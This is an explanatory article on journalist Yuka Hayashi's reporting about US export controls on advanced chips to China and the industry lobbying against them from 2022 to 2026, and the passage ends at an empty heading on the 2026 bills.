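# Yuka Hayashi's reporting on chip industry lobbying against US export controls

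## Who Yuka Hayashi is and what she reported

Yuka Hayashi is a journalist from Tokyo who covered trade and economic security from Washington for The Wall Street Journal. Her last years at the paper overlapped with a long dispute over chip exports to China. In October 2022 the US government sharply restricted sales to China of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and of the machines that make advanced chips. American chip companies, which earn a good deal of money in China, lobbied to keep the restrictions narrow. Hayashi wrote about the government's plans and the industry's reaction, though only two articles on the subject can be confirmed as hers.

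Yuka Hayashi is now a vice president at The Asia Group, an advisory firm. According to the firm's staff profile, *Yuka Hayashi*, she started at Reuters, covered economic policy, business and finance for Dow Jones in New York and Tokyo, and spent two decades at The Wall Street Journal. She was a correspondent in Tokyo from 2004 to 2015, and worked for a year of that time on the aftermath of the Fukushima nuclear accident. She then moved to Washington, where she covered economic and trade policy under Obama, Trump and Biden, according to the Hinrich Foundation's biography, also titled *Yuka Hayashi*.

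The dates suggest that "Trump" in the two biographies refers to his first term, not his second. Neither biography gives the date Hayashi left the Journal. Her exact last day is unconfirmed, but it very probably came before Trump returned to office in January 2025. On 1 February 2024, the Journal's editor in chief, Emma Tucker, told staff that the paper was closing its Washington business team and its Washington-based US-China team. Roush (2024), in *WSJ editor Tucker on DC layoffs*, printed her memo. Tucker did not name the people who were leaving, so the memo doesn't show whether Hayashi was one of them. By 12 June 2024, the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, was publishing Hayashi's work. Its *Yuka Hayashi* page lists her as a senior fellow, and the earliest paper there is about the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel.

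### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods or technology abroad, or requires government permission first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US controls on chips. A company with a foreign buyer checks whether BIS controls the product, and then whether the destination, customer or intended use means it needs an export licence, the government's permission for that sale. If it does, the company applies to BIS, which can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions.

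Afterwards BIS may check that the goods are being used as stated, but it seldom does. Of the 41,446 licences it issued in fiscal year 2021, only 1,030, about one in forty, received such a check, according to *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023), a chapter in a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

Foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List need a licence to receive American goods, but BIS can still approve sales to them. When BIS added SMIC, a leading Chinese chip manufacturer, it said it would normally refuse licences only for items uniquely required for making advanced chips, a policy known as a "presumption of denial". According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, BIS had approved 118 licences involving SMIC by April 2021, worth up to $42 billion.

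Critics in Congress cited similar figures. Rubio and Hawley (2023), two Republican senators writing to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, complained that BIS had approved 94 per cent of licence applications for China in 2020 and 88 per cent in 2021. Approval rates are an imperfect measure of how strict BIS is, since a company may not apply for a sale that it expects BIS to refuse. Still, they help explain why lobbyists fight over the wording of a licensing policy as well as over whether there should be one.

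American controls also apply to goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need a US licence if its maker used certain American technology or software. The rule affected Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2019. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, could no longer make chips for Huawei's design subsidiary because it could not use American design software on chips for Huawei.

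That reach is limited because, for many technologies, the United States controls too little of the supply chain. If it imposes a control that allied governments do not match, foreign rivals can still make the sale. American companies make this complaint more often than almost any other.

### What the October 2022 rules restricted

On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed controls on a whole sector, whereas the actions against Huawei and SMIC had targeted particular companies. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023) records that BIS used an interim final rule. An agency can put such a rule into force while it is still taking comments, so companies had a formal way to ask for changes. Earlier policy had informally aimed to keep Chinese chip factories two generations behind American ones, but the new aim was to stop them from advancing further. The government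 reasoned that blocking a few named buyers would not be enough because the same chips serve both civilian and military purposes, including autonomous weapons systems and the simulations that weapons designers run.

The rules created five licence requirements, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sets out:

- Sellers needed a licence for the top-end chips that train AI models and go into supercomputers.
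- They needed one for certain advanced chipmaking machines.
- The foreign direct product rule now extended to advanced computing chips and supercomputers, and to 28 firms that had helped China's military develop high-performance computing.
- Any item under BIS's regulations, however ordinary, needed a licence if the seller knew that it would help develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory making advanced ones.
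- American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to support such work at all.

"Advanced" had a technical definition for each type of chip. Logic chips, which do the calculating, counted as advanced if they were from the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below. These numbers are labels for manufacturing generations, and smaller means newer. For DRAM, a computer's working memory, the threshold was 18 nanometres. For NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, it was 128 layers or more.

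Where such lines fall determines who loses money, and the government knew it. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies three aims behind the October 2022 controls: to cut China off from advanced AI chips, to stop it from getting or making substitutes, and to reduce the harm to American companies' revenue by letting them keep selling less advanced products. Since officials had already accepted that revenue mattered, the industry's lobbying was about how much of it to give up, rather than a plain contest between security and profit.

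The limits were also hard to enforce. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst whom the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission quotes, argued that most tools for making 7-nanometre chips could plausibly serve a 28-nanometre production line too. A Chinese factory could buy a machine for the older line and use it on the newer one, and BIS had few means of finding out. This matters for chipmaking equipment makers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, because much of their China business was in tools that could serve either kind of line.

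The United States imposed its controls before seeking support from other governments. It secured Taiwan's cooperation, and then the Netherlands and Japan, both home to companies that make machines essential to advanced chip factories, agreed to related controls. Neither country copied the US restriction on how its own citizens may help Chinese chipmakers, so a Dutch engineer did not need the kind of government licence that an American needed to assist an advanced Chinese factory.

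### Who lobbies whom

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), founded in 1977, is the main trade association and lobbying group of US chip companies. Its members have different interests because Nvidia designs AI chips, Intel makes processors, and the equipment makers sell to the factories. Large companies also lobby for themselves. Fortune (2023), carrying a Bloomberg story, reported in July that the chief executives of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia were going to Washington to see administration officials and lawmakers.

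Chip companies need to lobby both the administration and Congress. BIS writes the rules and grants the licences, so a company that wants a threshold moved has to persuade the administration. Congress can pass laws that bind BIS, and its members can embarrass the administration for being lenient. Members often pushed for tighter controls, as Rubio and Hawley did in their letter.

Foreign companies also have a stake in the controls, because Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan run factories in China that depend on American equipment. Within days of the October 2022 rules, the US government let at least two non-Chinese chipmakers in China keep receiving restricted goods without their suppliers needing licences, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC received one-year waivers. The South Korean government treated the matter as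 a national concern. When Washington later made the Korean companies' waivers indefinite, a senior presidential secretary announced that their "most significant trade issues" were resolved, Fortune (2023) reported.

The arguments have changed little since then. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some parties want controls on advanced chips lifted to help American competitiveness and perhaps keep Chinese buyers reliant on American suppliers. Others respond that selling China these chips would fill gaps it cannot yet fill itself.

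### The articles that carry her name

The better documented of Hayashi's two confirmed articles is *US may restrict China's access to cloud to guard technology* (Hayashi, 2023), which Mint, an Indian newspaper, ran on 5 July 2023. In it, she reported that the Biden administration was preparing to limit Chinese companies' use of American cloud services, which rent out computing power over the internet. Providers such as Amazon and Microsoft would probably need government permission before letting Chinese customers use services that run on advanced AI chips. Mint named no co-author, but reprints sometimes drop one, so Hayashi may not have written the original alone.

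The article dealt with a gap in the October 2022 rules, which stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip at the time, but not from renting time on one in someone else's data centre. Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Journal that this was "totally legal", according to the centre's notice of the article. She also described a narrower remedy than banning certain chips from cloud services, which was to stop American providers from serving users with ties to the military, security or intelligence services of China and other countries of concern. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission noted an actual case, in which iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company under US sanctions, had rented cloud time on servers with Nvidia chips.

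Hayashi presented the plan as part of a wider series of moves the US and China were making against each other. Beijing had just announced export restrictions on metals used in advanced chips, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen was due in China within days.

Her other confirmed article, "U.S. Tightens Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China," dates from October 2023, when BIS tightened the rules. Google News lists Asa Fitch and Yuka Hayashi as its authors. Judging by the summary on the website OODA Loop, they mainly reported that sellers of chips just under the new thresholds would have to notify the government, which could then block the sale, and that the SIA had criticized the rules as too broad.

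Attributing stories beyond those two to Hayashi is less certain. On 12 June 2023 the Journal reported that Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, had told industry representatives that the Korean and Taiwanese waivers would continue. Hayashi may well have written that story, but the Asia Business Daily's *US Extends Waiver on Semiconductor Export Controls to China* credits only the newspaper, and Rubio and Hawley, who wrote a letter in response to the story, cite only its web address. The byline on another Journal report from that month, about possible new curbs on AI chips, is also unconfirmed.

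No article on Huawei or chips from the first Trump term has turned up under her name, although trade policy was her beat. Stech Ferek and FitzGerald (2019), in *Trump Administration Delays Ban on Huawei Working With U.S. Firms*, covered one of that term's main export-control stories for the Journal. Fitch and McKinnon (2022), in *U.S. Seeks to Further Restrict Cutting-Edge Chip Exports to China*, previewed the October 2022 rules for the paper. Several reporters evidently shared the subject, so it would be a mistake to credit Hayashi with all of the Journal's coverage.

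### What unnamed sources can establish

Hayashi attributed the cloud plan to "people familiar with the situation". Reporting on export controls relies heavily on such sources, because officials draft rules in private and companies do not want to offend the agency that decides on their licences. Readers can't tell from the phrase whether the source is an official testing the reaction to an idea, a colleague who hopes publicity will stop it, or a company that could lose sales. They have to trust that the reporter knows and has taken the source's motives into account.

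Reports like this are most reliable about what somebody is considering or has said in a meeting, and much less reliable about what will happen. Hayashi accordingly wrote that the rule, "if adopted", would "likely" require permission. Chan (2023) picked up the story for Bloomberg on 4 July in *Biden administration reportedly plans to curb Chinese companies' access to Amazon*. Such coverage spreads a report without adding a second, independent source.

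Later events can sometimes do the checking. Rubio and Hawley hedged their letter about the waivers with "if true" and "if this report is true", and in October 2023 the government did extend them, so the Journal's June story held up. (Even a correct report has a shelf life. The government later told TSMC that its authorisation for the Nanjing plant would end on 31 December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.)

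The accuracy of the cloud story is harder to judge. In May 2026, nearly three years after Hayashi's article and under another administration, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still described the cloud as a "largely unregulated" channel for Chinese access to computing power. It cited a Journal report that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, had been using around 2,300 chips remotely. The delay does not make Hayashi's article wrong, since a government can prepare a rule and then shelve it, but the article is evidence only of the government's intention in the summer of 2023.

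Motives are even harder to establish from outside. In the October 2022 Reuters story, industry sources said that the administration had always meant to spare foreign chipmakers in China and that the published rules had failed to do so. Anyone could confirm that exemptions followed, but not whether the omission was an oversight or officials gave way after companies complained. People in the industry had good reason to prefer the first explanation.

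Accounts of lobbying meetings have the same weakness. The Taipei Times (2023) carried a Bloomberg report that chip executives had warned officials in July 2023 that export controls could damage American leadership of the industry. The officials reportedly listened but made no commitments. The sources wanted anonymity because the talks were private. Their account is decent evidence of what the executives argued, but we would need sales figures, research budgets and the record of foreign competitors to judge whether the controls would do that damage.

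## The 2023 campaign against tighter chip rules

In late June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Commerce Department might require licences to export the processors that Nvidia had modified for China to fall under the October 2022 limits. The department could act as early as July, according to Fox Business' *US weighs new restrictions on AI chip exports to China*, which credited the Journal without naming a reporter. The Journal also reported that the administration might restrict leasing cloud services to Chinese AI companies, though probably not until after Janet Yellen's visit to China in early July. Hayashi's own article on the cloud plan appeared about a week later.

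Nvidia's A800 is a version of its A100 chip that moves data more slowly, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Leads Selloff After Report of More US AI Chip Curbs* (2023) explained. The slower speed kept it outside the October 2022 rules, which covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia then modified its newer H100 for China to make the H800. In both cases Nvidia had mainly slowed the connections, though news stories often described the chips as simply less powerful.

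Investors seem to have thought the news was worse for Nvidia's Chinese customers than for Nvidia. On 28 June Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 3.2 per cent and closed down 1.8 per cent, as CNN's Laura He reported in *Nvidia says US curbs on AI chip sales to China ...*. In Shenzhen, Inspur Electronic Information, which supplies AI hardware, fell by 10 per cent, the most the exchange allowed, and another 5.3 per cent the next day. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote that the US "could ruin China's AI party", because Chinese chips lacked the software and tools developed around Nvidia's. But Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence told Bloomberg that Chinese firms might get the chips through other countries, and he expected no major long-term effect.

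Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told an investment conference that a ban would have no "immediate material impact" because demand elsewhere was so strong. But she warned that in the long run American industry would permanently lose the chance to compete in one of the world's largest markets. China and Hong Kong had accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue the year before.

Soon after the Journal's report, two sources told Reuters that officials were considering a lower limit on computing power and might update the rules by late July, about a month away, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia sees permanent loss of opportunities from China export curbs*.

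### The July meetings

The chief executives of Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm went to Washington on Monday 17 July to oppose new export controls, though they did not expect to stop them all. Leonard and King (2023), in *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China*, reported for Bloomberg that the companies saw an opportunity because new controls might upset the administration's attempts to repair relations with Beijing.

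Pat Gelsinger of Intel, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm met Secretary of State Antony Blinken, the State Department confirmed. They also met Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and Lael Brainard, the president's chief economic adviser, according to a Reuters source cited in The Business Standard's *Chip companies, top US officials discuss China policy*. A second source said the talks also covered how to speed up payments under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Raimondo was in charge of both the law's $39 billion subsidy programme and the department that writes the export controls, so she had reason to heed a warning that the controls would hurt the factories.

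Gelsinger told officials that without Chinese orders there would be much less need for projects such as Intel's planned factory complex in Ohio, according to people who described the meetings for Bloomberg's *Chip CEOs Urge US to Study Impact of China Curbs* (2023). China was Intel's largest sales region and provided about a quarter of its revenue, and he had been in Beijing earlier that month to launch an AI chip. Two days after the meetings, he made the same case publicly at the Aspen Security Forum in Colorado, saying, "If I have 20% or 30% less market, I need to build less factories."

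Nvidia made about a fifth of its sales in China, and the proposed change targeted its products. Huang argued that limiting sales of some Nvidia chips had only made the alternatives more popular.

Qualcomm depended on China the most, for more than 60 per cent of its revenue, but that revenue came mainly from phone makers such as Xiaomi and had little to do with AI chips. It was particularly worried about its special permit to sell 4G phone chips to Huawei, which no other company had. What Amon said about the permit in the meetings is not public.

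The three asked the administration to study the effects of its existing controls and to pause before adding more. They also argued that the controls weren't working, because Chinese customers replaced the banned chips with larger numbers of permitted ones and used good software to make up the difference. If so, the 2022 rules had cost Nvidia less than one might think, since it was selling those extra chips, but a ban on the permitted chips would end those sales.

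The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) published its own appeal that same Monday morning. *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) urged the administration to "refrain from further restrictions" until it had consulted industry and experts more fully on whether the controls were narrow, clear and coordinated with allies. It also asked the US and Chinese governments to ease tensions, and described China as the largest market for "commodity semiconductors", meaning ordinary chips sold in bulk. That emphasis was shrewd, because by the SIA's count China bought $180 billion of chips in 2022, about a third of the world's total, and the planned rules concerned only a small part of that trade.

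### The answers

The officials listened but made no commitments, according to Bloomberg's sources. Sullivan gave a fuller reply at Aspen that Friday. He agreed with the executives that controls should form a "small yard, high fence", with strict limits on a few technologies, and said the administration's controls already did. He said that most sales of American-designed chips to China had "continued unabated", and that more restrictions might follow, but only after "deep consultation" with companies.

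Republicans in Congress thought even that was too accommodating. Before the executives arrived, Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, told Bloomberg that he was "alarmed" to see American chief executives arguing for weaker controls, and that he wanted the administration to tighten them. National Review reported that Senator Marco Rubio accused the three men of "putting profits ahead of national security". Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was milder. The committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023) praised the October 2022 rules and called an update "vital".

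None of the three had a vote on the rules, but their criticism made it politically risky for the administration to be seen giving way. Gallagher could also threaten to call the companies to a hearing about whether they were complying with the controls, and two people told The New York Times that he had discussed doing so.

### The New York Times account

No new rules appeared in late July, August or September. *Big chipmakers are lobbying to protect their China business*, Communications Today's reprint of a New York Times article from 5 October, reported that the campaign had "contributed to the delay" of the restrictions and narrowed the list of changes under consideration. The article, which TipRanks credits to Tripp Mickle, David McCabe and Ana Swanson, drew on interviews with two dozen people in government, industry and policy organisations.

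For that claim, the article cites only "two people familiar with the process", who could have come from the government or the industry. Either might overstate the influence of lobbying, since lobbyists like to look effective and an official who wanted stricter rules might blame corporate pressure for the delay. A Commerce Department spokesperson more or less rejected the claim, saying that officials carefully designed the timing and scope of controls "to have the maximum impact", but the department would say that whether or not the claim was true.

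The article is stronger on how the campaign worked. The three companies pressed the SIA to issue its July statement. No member objected to the draft, but several said afterwards that it made them uneasy because the government had just committed about $50 billion to the industry. The chief executives also spoke to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who favoured limiting China's access to American chips and whose think tank worked on national security.

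Nvidia's contacts with think tanks caused the most trouble. Huang met the leaders of the Atlantic Council and of CSIS, where the researcher Gregory Allen supported the controls. Word spread that Nvidia had questioned Allen's work, and several people, including Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, called CSIS to say they feared the company was trying to sideline him. Nvidia denied ever questioning his research. CSIS said that Nvidia had done nothing improper and that its eventual donation of $65,000 was less than 1 per cent of the think tank's annual total. Allen kept his job and told the Times that his chief executive had "absolutely no intention" of firing him. Intel likewise denied a report that its staff had questioned whether National Security Council aides understood chips.

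### What the October 2023 rules changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rules on 17 October. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) summarises the main change, which was to drop connection speed from the test for a restricted chip. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded the old threshold for computing performance, however slowly it exchanged data. The A800 and H800, which had been exempt because of their slower connections, lost that exemption at once.

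BIS expected companies to look for another way around the rules, so it added a second threshold, for "performance density", which is a chip's computing performance divided by its area. Without it, a designer could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each below the main threshold, for the customer to use together. A chip that exceeded either threshold was now restricted.

BIS required sellers to notify the government before selling chips just below the limits to China, and the government then had 25 days to decide whether to demand a licence. A senior official called this range the "gray zone", according to a Bloomberg report in The Columbian, because a buyer with enough money could still build AI systems from slightly inferior chips. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a memo by the law firm Wiley, one band of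 the new scale started at a performance score of 1,600, a third of the main threshold of 4,800, if the chip's density was also high enough.

BIS also tried to prevent evasion by extending the licence requirement for restricted chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in any country, and to more than 40 countries through which chips might reach China. It controlled more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and it put two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List, so that factories abroad would need a licence to make chips for them. The listings at least partly answered Nvidia's complaint that controls would help its Chinese rivals.

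The rules were looser in one respect, because BIS exempted most chips for consumer products such as phones, computers and electric cars, although it wanted to be notified of sales of a few high-end gaming chips. It also did not restrict cloud services and only asked for comments on the risks, so the gap Hayashi had written about in July remained. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argued for addressing that gap through monitoring and more targeted controls rather than a blanket ban, much as Emily Weinstein had.

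Raimondo told reporters that the goal was "the same goal that has always been", according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023). Radio Free Asia's *US expands chip export ban to China* (2023) quotes her as saying that the "vast majority" of chip exports to China would be unaffected and that China would go on importing "billions of dollars" of chips. The SIA called the controls "overly broad" and unilateral, and warned that they would "encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere". Raimondo was right about chip exports as a whole, but the SIA was concerned about customers' future choices, which nobody could yet measure. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 7.8 per cent that day, but the company repeated that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results.

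The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered the industry's arguments at greater length in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It had received 43 public comments on the October 2022 rules. It conceded that consulting companies beforehand reduces unintended consequences and that unilateral controls can put American companies at a disadvantage. It also accepted that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gap, and said it had therefore aimed at items China did not yet make. BIS did not dispute one commenter's argument that revenue from China pays for research, but replied that such concerns "cannot deter" it from protecting national security.

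BIS was firmer with companies that had wanted more time to adjust before rules took effect. It answered that a six-month wait in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on the equipment the agency meant to keep from them.

### How far the lobbying worked

The campaign failed on the chips that mattered most to Nvidia. The companies asked for a pause and a study, but three months later, in October, BIS restricted the A800 and H800 and began monitoring the tier below them. Those rules fit Steinfeld's (2025) judgment in *Chips, China, and Choke Points* that the Biden administration "appeared willing to accept some costs for domestic industry" for the sake of security.

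There is better evidence that lobbying delayed the rules. Reuters' sources had expected the update by late July and it came in mid-October, which gave Nvidia about eleven more weeks to sell its China-specific chips without a licence. But the administration had its own reasons to wait. The Journal reported in June, before the chief executives visited Washington, that it was holding back the cloud measure because of Yellen's trip. On the day of their visit, according to one of Reuters' sources, officials had not yet chosen a performance threshold. The rules also had to reflect negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands. Lobbying probably added to the delay, but there is no way to tell by how much.

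It is harder still to show that the lobbying narrowed the rules. The consumer exemption is the clearest concession, and Bloomberg linked it to the year of public comment, which was open to anyone. The administration gave up little by granting it, since officials had wanted to spare less sensitive sales from the start. Companies also helped shape the technical details. After commenters complained that nobody could be sure how to calculate the old performance measure, BIS reworked it with an advisory committee through which it consults industry.

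The October package, as BIS summarised it, included no measures against Qualcomm's Huawei permit or the sales to Inspur subsidiaries that Intel and Nvidia had worried about. There is little basis for counting these omissions as lobbying successes, because the only evidence that the permit or the sales were at risk comes from two industry executives, who told the Times what they had feared. There is also little basis for counting the absence of a cloud rule, because Amazon and Microsoft had the most to lose from one and none of the accounts of the July meetings mentions the subject.

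Spending figures don't settle the matter either. Hsiao reports in *Chipmakers step up lobbying in the US* that chipmakers' spending on lobbying Congress rose by more than 70 per cent in three years, but that measures their effort, not its results. They were also unlikely to find leniency on China in Congress in 2023.

### Raimondo and Nvidia after the rules

In November Nvidia told investors that sales to China and the other affected countries would "decline significantly" that quarter, and that growth elsewhere would more than make up for it. Fortune (2023) reported that Kress also said the company was working on new chips that would not trigger the restrictions. Nvidia had taken the same approach with the A800.

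At a forum in California in early December, Raimondo described a pattern in which her department drew a "cutline" and companies designed a new chip just below it. If they did so again in a way that enabled China to do AI, she said, "I am going to control it the very next day."

About a week later, the Commerce Secretary sounded friendlier. She told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China" because most of them would go to commercial uses. Only the most powerful chips, which could train China's leading models, could not be sold. She also said Huang had recently told her that Nvidia did not want to break the rules and would work with her department once it knew what they were. Both remarks appear in the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia in talks with Biden administration about AI chip sales to China*. Nvidia still had a problem, because she had just warned its engineers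 not to rely on the published thresholds for what they could sell.

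## Lobbying after Hayashi left the Journal

By June 2024 Hayashi was publishing with a think tank, and other reporters covered what the chip companies did next. Bloomberg and Reuters followed the equipment makers' campaign that year. Fortune and others reported on Nvidia's dealings with the second Trump administration, which restricted exports of one of its chips in April 2025 and allowed them again in August in return for a share of the proceeds.

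### The equipment makers in 2024

Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research objected mainly to unilateral controls, because a Chinese factory they could not supply might order from Tokyo Electron in Japan or ASML in the Netherlands. The Japanese and Dutch governments were resisting American pressure to tighten their own restrictions. The argument is stronger for Tokyo Electron, since ASML mainly makes lithography machines, which none of the three American companies sells.

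Hawkins (2024) reported for Bloomberg, in *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals*, that the companies fought for months against proposals to restrict particular Chinese firms, including six suppliers to Huawei, and warned of catastrophic harm to their business. According to The Wire China, the companies also hired the consulting firm of Bruce Mehlman, a well-known Washington lobbyist, and sent many letters to members of Congress and federal agencies.

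The three American companies had support in the president's own party. In August a group of California Democrats, whose state is home to all three, wrote that another round of controls "could send longstanding U.S. companies into a death spiral". John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican and the Democrat who led the House committee on competition with China, responded to that concern. Alper and Shepardson reported for Reuters, in *US lawmakers press top chip equipment makers for details on China sales*, that the two had written to the three American companies, Tokyo Electron and ASML. They acknowledged the worry about competitiveness but said tighter controls "simply are not mutually exclusive with a robust and thriving" industry. They only asserted this, but they also asked each company for details of its sales to China. That request was more useful, because figures from all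 five would help show whether foreign rivals were picking up business that the Americans lost.

The administration tried to resolve the complaint by getting allies to join its export controls. In the summer it threatened to use the foreign direct product rule to limit foreign companies' sales to China directly. Japan and the Netherlands considered this a draconian overreach, and by November they had little interest in a deal with a government that was about to leave office.

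Bloomberg called the rules then being prepared a "partial win" for the equipment makers. Officials planned to add only some of the Huawei suppliers to the Entity List and to leave out ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which was trying to develop memory for AI chips. Most of the hundred or more new listings would be Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment, rather than factories that buy it. American equipment makers lose a customer when the US lists a factory, but listing a Chinese toolmaker may weaken a competitor.

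The win was partial because officials still meant to list two SMIC factories and restrict more types of tools. They also planned to exempt Japan and the Netherlands from the foreign direct product rule, so the imbalance the companies had complained about would remain. Tokyo Electron's shares rose by as much as 10 per cent on the news.

BIS issued the rules in December 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, it added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. CXMT was still not on the list in September 2025 and could buy American equipment. Lobbying may have helped keep it off, but the allies' refusal to act also gave officials a reason to hold back.

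A person familiar with the equipment makers' discussions told The Wire China that the companies had "played a very smart game". They cooperated enough to persuade officials that narrow, targeted rules would work, while continuing to do "a ton of business in China". A former senior Commerce official said Nvidia's lobbyists "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more influence over where it was drawn if they had accepted that there would be one. The comparison is a little unfair to Nvidia, because AI chips were the main thing the government wanted to keep from China, while much of the equipment makers' business was selling tools for older chips, which officials had never planned to stop.

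### The H20

After the October 2023 rules restricted the A800 and H800, Nvidia announced another China-specific chip, the H20. It was a version of the H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which suited it to running trained AI models. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of H20s to China in 2024.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement was not formally a ban, but Nvidia evidently did not expect to get licences soon, since it announced a $5.5 billion accounting loss on chips and orders it could no longer use as planned. Lim (2025) reported in Fortune, in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*, that Nvidia's shares fell almost 7 per cent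 in after-hours trading and AMD's fell 7.6 per cent. Marc Einstein, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the magazine that chip controls would probably be part of any trade deal with China.

The administration was soon trading export controls for Chinese concessions. In May BIS told suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. A former official who served under both Trump and Biden told The Wire China that the government was in a "transactional environment" in which export controls "aren't in vogue".

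Huang took Nvidia's case directly to the president. The company argued that commercial chip sales are no more of a security threat than sales of airliners or pickup trucks. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and the MI308 to China, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Asked that month whether Nvidia might also sell China a reduced version of its next-generation chip, Trump said of Huang, "I think he's coming to see me again about that."

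Most exporters had no such access. Current and former officials said that the Commerce Department had stopped approving licences, that tens of thousands of applications were waiting, and that specialist staff had left.

The share of proceeds raised a legal question. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids the federal government from taxing exports and that a separate statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licences. Whether either provision applied depended on details of the arrangement that were still emerging.

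People who had worked on the controls objected on security grounds. Liza Tobin, who was China director on the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, said the United States had "handed China the key to unlock their biggest constraint" in AI. In her view, China intends to become self-reliant whatever Washington does but cannot yet make good enough AI chips, so the H20 would meet its needs until it can. Nvidia's case for selling depends on the opposite expectation, that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep wanting them.

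Beijing's behaviour gave some support to Tobin. After the approval, it raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, so an American licence was no longer enough to make a sale. The Congressional Research Service thought Beijing might be using the security concerns to press for better chips.

### Priority for American buyers

While Nvidia was winning over the White House, some senators were backing the GAIN AI Act, which would make it serve American customers first. The measure was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, an attractive place for it because Congress passes one every year. Supporters said it would relieve shortages at home as well as limit exports to China. One supporter described it as a rule to "serve American buyers first", with a check that foreign sales caused no domestic backlog, according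 to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025).

Faisal (2026) recounts in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia lobbied to have the measure removed, the White House backed the company, and Congress left it out. This is one of the clearest successes in the industry's long campaign, since Nvidia opposed a specific text and Congress dropped it. But because the White House wanted the same thing, it is hard to say whether Nvidia would have won alone.

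Senator Jim Banks, the Republican behind the measure, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired "dozens of lobbyists" against it. Banks's figure would be hard to check because companies report their total lobbying spending to Congress each quarter and list the subjects they lobbied on, but do not have to say how much they spent on each bill.

### The H200 and the January 2026 policy

Huang had said in 2025 that he planned to sell China something better than the H20. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. He said the government would take 25 per cent this time.

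BIS put the decision into its licensing policy in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. Sellers had to show, among other things, that there was enough supply for customers in the United States. The supply condition partly resembled the bill Nvidia had just helped to defeat, but it left the judgment to officials, who could be lenient, and a later administration could drop it without asking Congress.

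Huang confirmed to senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's planned White House ballroom a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke of a "huge corruption scandal". Trump also holds Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. The timing does not prove that the donation influenced the decision. The administration had already approved the H20 in August, and Huang had been pressing for more since then.

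Nvidia has gained less from the decision than one might expect. Faisal reports that by December 2026 the company had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors not to count on any revenue from China, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

### The 2026 bills

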